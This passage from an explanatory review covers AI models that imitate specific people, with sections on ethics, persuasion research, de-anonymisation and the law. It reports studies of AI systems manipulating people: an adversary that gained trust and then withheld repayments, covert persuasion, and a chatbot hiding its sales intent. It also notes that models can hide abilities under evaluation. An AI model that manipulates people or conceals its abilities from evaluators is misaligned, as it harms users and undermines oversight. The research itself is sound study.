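The size of the gap is partly due to the researchers' choice of positions where the rating matters. The concepts describe only the current board, so the results may not apply to planning several moves ahead. Jiao and colleagues do not claim that language models work the same way, or that weak answers mean a model is deliberately hiding its abilities.

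Testing a model only while it imitates a less capable person can badly underestimate what it can do. Jiao and colleagues recommend testing models under different instructions and roles, and checking whether small interventions improve their performance. Similarly, training an AI to act like a trusted person as a safety measure may restrict its behaviour without removing its other abilities, which a different input or a little retraining could bring back.

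When Maia-2 predicts the moves of low-rated players, it resembles the human simulator in the vault. Its internal numbers encode the threat, but it outputs the move of a player who missed it. The researchers could correct this by retraining because they knew the best move in every position. The same retraining would not be possible for tampering that people cannot detect, because nobody would have the correct answers.

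## Exploiting, impersonating and replacing the person modelled

Anyone who has a model of a person's decisions can question it, compete against it or use it to do work, whether or not that person knows. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) sets out the ethical problems this raises. The paper defines a *mimetic model* as one that learns from a specific individual's data, produces new behaviour, and responds to people or situations.

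"Mimetic Models: Ethical Implications of AI that Acts Like You" distinguishes three roles besides the target, the person being modelled. The *creator* builds the model, the *operator* uses it, and the *interactor* talks to it, plays against it or watches it. One person can hold several roles, and who could be harmed depends on who holds which roles.

| Use of the model | Operator | Interactor | Who may lose |
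|---|---|---|---|
| Practising for a match | The target's opponent | The same opponent | The target, and rivals who have no such model |
| Rehearsing a job interview | The applicant | The applicant | The interviewer, who is the target, and other applicants |
| Replacing a tutor | The tutor's employer | Pupils | The tutor, and the pupils if the copy teaches badly |
| Answering the target's own email | The target | Correspondents | Correspondents, and the target if the copy misbehaves |
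| Staging a match between champions of different eras | A broadcaster | Spectators | The champions, whose reputations may suffer |

Deception is one danger, for example when a scammer uses a copy to pose as someone the victim trusts. But most of the problems in the table would remain even if everybody knew which agents were models and whom they imitated. For example, a tutor can still lose her job to a copy that is clearly labelled.

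### Rehearsing on a copy

Chess players have long studied their opponents' published games, but have had to work out for themselves what an opponent would do in a new position. An individual model predicts this for them. A player can try a move against it, take it back and try another, or have a strong engine play against the model to search for weaknesses.

The invented position shows what this could be worth. Suppose a player can either make a quiet move, which gives her a 50% chance of winning, or steer the game so that her opponent faces the choice between the block, the king move and the queen capture. Her own chances are then 38%, 45% or 60%, depending on what the opponent does. Against an average weak player, who captures half the time, the trap gives her 51%, hardly better than the quiet move. If a personal model shows that this opponent captures 80% of the time, the trap is worth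 56%. If he captures only 20% of the time, it is worth 46% and she should avoid it. (Both figures assume that he divides his other choices between the block and the king move as weak players usually do.)

The tricking effect in team chess shows that programs can set such traps, but McIlroy-Young and colleagues call it an open question whether people would learn more from playing against a copy of someone than from studying that person's old games. Personal models have improved predictions of grandmasters only slightly, so the advantage of having one may be larger among amateurs. A contest becomes less fair if only one player has such a model.

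Unlike in a chess game, both sides in a job interview can gain from better preparation. An interviewer may welcome an applicant who knows which parts of her experience to describe. But the applicant could also learn what to conceal, or discover that the interviewer went through a difficult divorce and use this to win his sympathy. Someone with a copy of the other person can try again and again without revealing anything, whereas people who sound each other out in person both reveal something and rarely get a second try.

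Some Uber teams already practise presentations on a "Dara AI" before they meet chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi, he said on a podcast (Fast Company, 2026). It is unclear how the engineers trained it, and he says they won't share the code with him. Khosrowshahi has far more power than the employees who use the copy of him, and better presentations may save him time. A manager who rehearsed a pay negotiation on a copy of an employee could do more harm.

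Rehearsing with a copy of someone helps only if the copy reacts as that person would. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found in one experiment that digital twins responded less than their human counterparts to a prompt to consider the other side, although slightly different wording may explain this. An applicant who practised on such a copy might drop an argument that would have worked on the real interviewer.

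### Training a system to steer choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, automated the search for weaknesses in human decision-making. They first trained a neural network to predict people's next choice in a simple task from their earlier choices and rewards. They then used this network as a simulated person and trained a second network, the *adversary*, against it by trial and error. The adversary decided what the simulated person would see or earn next, and received a reward when that person behaved as the adversary was meant to make them behave. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people.

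| Task | People who supplied training data | New people tested | Adversary's aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares | 484 | 157 | Make people prefer one square | They chose it 70% of the time |
| Press a key for common shapes but not for rare ones | 770 | 139 | Cause errors by changing the order of the shapes | 11.7 errors per person, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Invest money with a partner | 232 | 209 | Keep as much money as possible | It earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random |

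In the first task, the adversary decided before each choice which squares would give a reward, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. It got round this limit by timing the rewards. If it assigns both squares' rewards only when a person has a 90% chance of choosing the favoured square, she will collect about 22 of that square's 25 rewards and only two or three of the other's. She then has good reason to think the favoured square is better, even though both offered the same number of rewards.

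In the investment task, people received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could send any part to the adversary. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the adversary chose how much to return. It repaid generously at first to gain people's trust, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. Another version, trained instead to equalise earnings and tested on 155 people, left a smaller gap between the two sides' earnings than random repayments did.

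The adversary used a population model, so it did not need a record of each person's past behaviour. It adjusted to the person's choices during the game in the first and third tasks, but had no information about the individual in the key-pressing task. People who keep their data private can therefore still be vulnerable to a system trained on other people's data.

The adversary did need a good model of people, however. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm instead, it steered simulated people to the chosen square only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the adversary trained on the human model and tested on the same simulated people. Both adversaries decided every reward on offer, which gave them far more control than someone trying to change a person's political views has.

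### Does personal information make AI more persuasive?

A prominent experiment seemed to show that AI becomes much more persuasive when it is given facts about the person it is talking to. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than when they debated a person who did not have them.

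That figure compares GPT-4 with a human debater, so it does not isolate the effect of personal information. GPT-4 without the facts had odds 22% higher than a human debater's. With the facts, its odds were about 1.49 times as high as without them (1.81/1.22). The researchers originally reported this difference as statistically significant, but in September 2026 they corrected a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives a P value of 0.07 and a plausible range from a 3% decrease in the odds to a 128% increase. The experiment was too small to show whether the facts had no effect or a large one.

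*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, which tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Some models were given a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and some were also trained on data that included demographic and political details. Personal information increased the change in opinion by only 0.43 points overall on a 100-point scale, and by less than 1 point with every method tested. Telling the models to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points, although the changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

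Hackenburg and colleagues also used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. A chatbot then generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made open-source chatbots 2.3 points more persuasive and commercial ones about 0.6 points more persuasive. For the open-source chatbots, learning how people in general respond helped several times as much as personal information did.

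One possible reason is that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying many arguments. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 asked people very few questions about what they believed or wanted, yet persuaded them at least as well as human persuaders did.

Tailoring can also backfire if the information about the person is wrong. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed participants charity appeals written for one of 24 groups, defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity, and let them give away part of a ten-cent bonus. Tailored appeals had an advantage in only one of the two experiments. In the other, appeals written for someone very different from the participant did worse.

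These experiments gave the persuader a few facts or opinions, not a model of the individual's past decisions. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) comes closer. It gives a language model a participant's details and ratings of up to seven earlier messages, then has it predict how that person will rate a new one. Someone with such a model could test hundreds of messages on it and send only those with the highest predicted ratings. The experiments on tailoring don't show how well this would work. If the model is inaccurate, the search may find messages that score well only because of its errors.

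In everyday use, a chatbot may also have few chances to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for four weeks, then continued the experiment for eight more. The researchers asked participants who already used an AI assistant to bring a summary of their preferences from it. For one group, the chatbot began to argue quietly against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

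The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions in another group by 0.36. The chatbot never mentioned basic income to about 40% of people in the hidden campaign, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. The study did not test whether personal information helped, but knowing how someone would respond to an argument about a subject is of little use if the subject never comes up.

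### Naming an anonymous person

As described earlier, researchers can often identify one chess player among thousands from 100 or fewer of their games. Deleting the names from a set of decisions is therefore not enough to make it anonymous, because someone with a named record of the same people's decisions may be able to match the two. The behaviour of a model trained on nameless records may also reveal whose they were.

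In chess, identifying players from their moves mainly threatens people who want to play anonymously. In their study of behavioural stylometry, McIlroy-Young and colleagues note that well-informed observers already guess who owns strong anonymous accounts from the openings they play. Software makes it possible to identify ordinary players too. The researchers also worry about more sensitive fields. For instance, if a hospital published its doctors' decisions without names, similar methods might reveal who made a controversial one.

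The reported accuracies assume that the right person is among the candidates. Suppose a program that always names the closest match is right 90% of the time when this is true, but the right person is among the candidates only half the time. The program will then be right only 45% of the time overall, and anyone who relies on it to accuse players of using second accounts, for example, will accuse the wrong person more often than the right one.

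### Experts and champions who never agreed

In a recent case of unauthorised copying, the writing assistant Grammarly offered paying users an "expert review" tool that gave feedback in the name of well-known authors and academics, including Stephen King and Steven Pinker. According to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*, some of the experts were dead, and none appears to have given permission.

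The journalist Julia Angwin, one of the people named, sued Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, in March 2026. According to *Grammarly Lawsuit Alleges Software Uses Names of Journalists, Authors*, her complaint alleges that the company used the names and published work of hundreds of experts to produce advice they never gave. Superhuman withdrew the tool and, in a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *Grammarly Is Facing a Class Action Lawsuit*, promised a new version that would give experts "real control" over how they are represented, including the choice not to appear.

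The company said the suggestions were "inspired by" published work and drew on other companies' language models, so the tool may not have modelled any individual. McIlroy-Young and colleagues expect reputational harm to grow with a copy's accuracy, because people dismiss a poor copy as a caricature. The Grammarly case may be an exception, because a user who receives a single comment under King's name cannot judge how closely it resembles what he would have written, and the name alone may make it convincing.

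Researchers have also built models of famous chess players from their published games, and these are easier to check. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine using such models to settle what would have happened if Bobby Fischer had not forfeited his 1975 title match against Anatoly Karpov. They warn that the result could change how people see both players. A match between the models Badanin built in 2026 would be poor evidence, because training on a player's own games helped to predict Karpov's moves but not Fischer's. A rough model of Karpov would be playing something close to a generic strong player.

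### Consent, pay and responsibility

People who publish their decisions have not necessarily agreed to let others model them. A Lichess player knows that others can look up her games, but she may not expect a program to estimate what she would do in positions she has never faced, or a rival to spend hours querying it. Opponents have always drawn conclusions from public games, which is a reason to treat this as ordinary research. But McIlroy-Young and colleagues argue that a model may find patterns no human would notice, so using it could require consent even when the data are public.

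A copy that can do a person's work may reduce what that person earns. In one example, a tutoring company uses a copy of a popular tutor while she is ill. If the customers are just as happy, the company may stop employing her, then replace its other tutors with the same copy. Automation usually replaces people who do generic work, but this kind of copy is valuable because it reproduces what makes one person unusual, and that person previously had no substitute. Chess champions such as Magnus Carlsen have charged up to tens of thousands of dollars for a single game, and a convincing copy could lower that price.

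People who control an AI copy of themselves could benefit from it. A chess coach might offer thousands of students cheap practice games against her copy and charge much more for her own time. Students who could never afford the coach would also benefit. Other people might use a copy to try out a dating site or to answer more email than they could alone.

Consent is then no longer a problem for the target, but it may be for the people who deal with her copy. Someone who receives a warm thank-you message may value it for the effort it seems to have taken. The target might also make her copy more polite than she is. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ask whether this is more deceptive than following advice on how to write politely, but do not settle the question.

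Responsibility for what a copy does also depends on who operates it. A man who often makes offensive comments could send copies of himself to many dating sites and offend far more people than he could in person. Since he chose to send them, it seems reasonable to hold him responsible. But if an employer's copy of a tutor is rude to pupils, the tutor's reputation may suffer even though she didn't control the copy. It would be fairer to hold the employer responsible, and the copy's creator too if the rudeness comes from a fault in the model.

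### Which safeguards would help

Asking for the target's consent would prevent cases like Grammarly's, but it cannot protect people from systems trained on other people's data, like the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues built. Limits on how much of a person's data can be used have the same weakness. They would also have to be very strict, since 20 chess games or a fifth of a two-hour interview can improve predictions.

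Telling people what they are interacting with may not make them harder to influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot tried to get people to choose sponsored products. Even when the researchers labelled these products and warned participants in advance, 55.5% chose one, only slightly fewer than without the warning. The share fell to 40.7% when the chatbot was instructed to hide its intentions. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) found that labels did not change how persuasive political messages were. Disclosure to the person modelled serves another purpose, because people cannot object to a copy they don't know about.

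Behavioural stylometry could help to detect copies. For example, a chess site might notice that the moves on an account no longer resemble its owner's. But the more accurate a copy is, the harder it would be to detect. This method would also require the site to keep a behavioural profile of every player, which creates the privacy risk described above.

### What the law covers

American laws on digital replicas mostly protect how a person looks and sounds. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 covers a person's name, photograph, voice and likeness. Two California laws from the same year define a digital replica as a highly realistic electronic representation that is readily identifiable as someone's voice or visual likeness. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, uses nearly the same definition.

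A program that plays chess like Carlsen has neither his voice nor his face, so these definitions of a replica do not cover it. Selling it under his name could still break state laws against the commercial use of a person's name without permission. One of the California laws also restricts contracts that let a replica do work the person would otherwise have done. Such a clause is unenforceable if the contract lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the person had no lawyer or union to represent them. But the definition would not cover a text-only copy of a tutor.

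Privacy law comes closer to covering a model of someone's decisions. California's consumer privacy act counts inferences about a person's preferences, behaviour and abilities as personal information, but it applies only to businesses that meet certain thresholds.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban would not cover a game with smiley faces, but it might cover a system that persuaded people to hand over their savings. The act also requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines unless this is obvious. Its rules on deepfakes cover images, audio and video, but not decisions.

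The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is broader and applies to any information about an identifiable person. Its definition of profiling includes automated predictions of someone's preferences, behaviour or performance at work. A company that builds an individual model from named records therefore needs a legal basis, such as the target's consent or the company's own legitimate interests, if the target's interests and rights do not outweigh them. The company generally has to inform the target, who may have a right to object.

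The finished model may itself be personal data, depending on what others can learn from it. A player vector that can be used to identify the player among thousands of people would be hard to call anonymous. The GDPR does not protect dead people such as Fischer. It also exempts purely personal activities, so an amateur who models next week's opponent at home probably does not need the opponent's permission.
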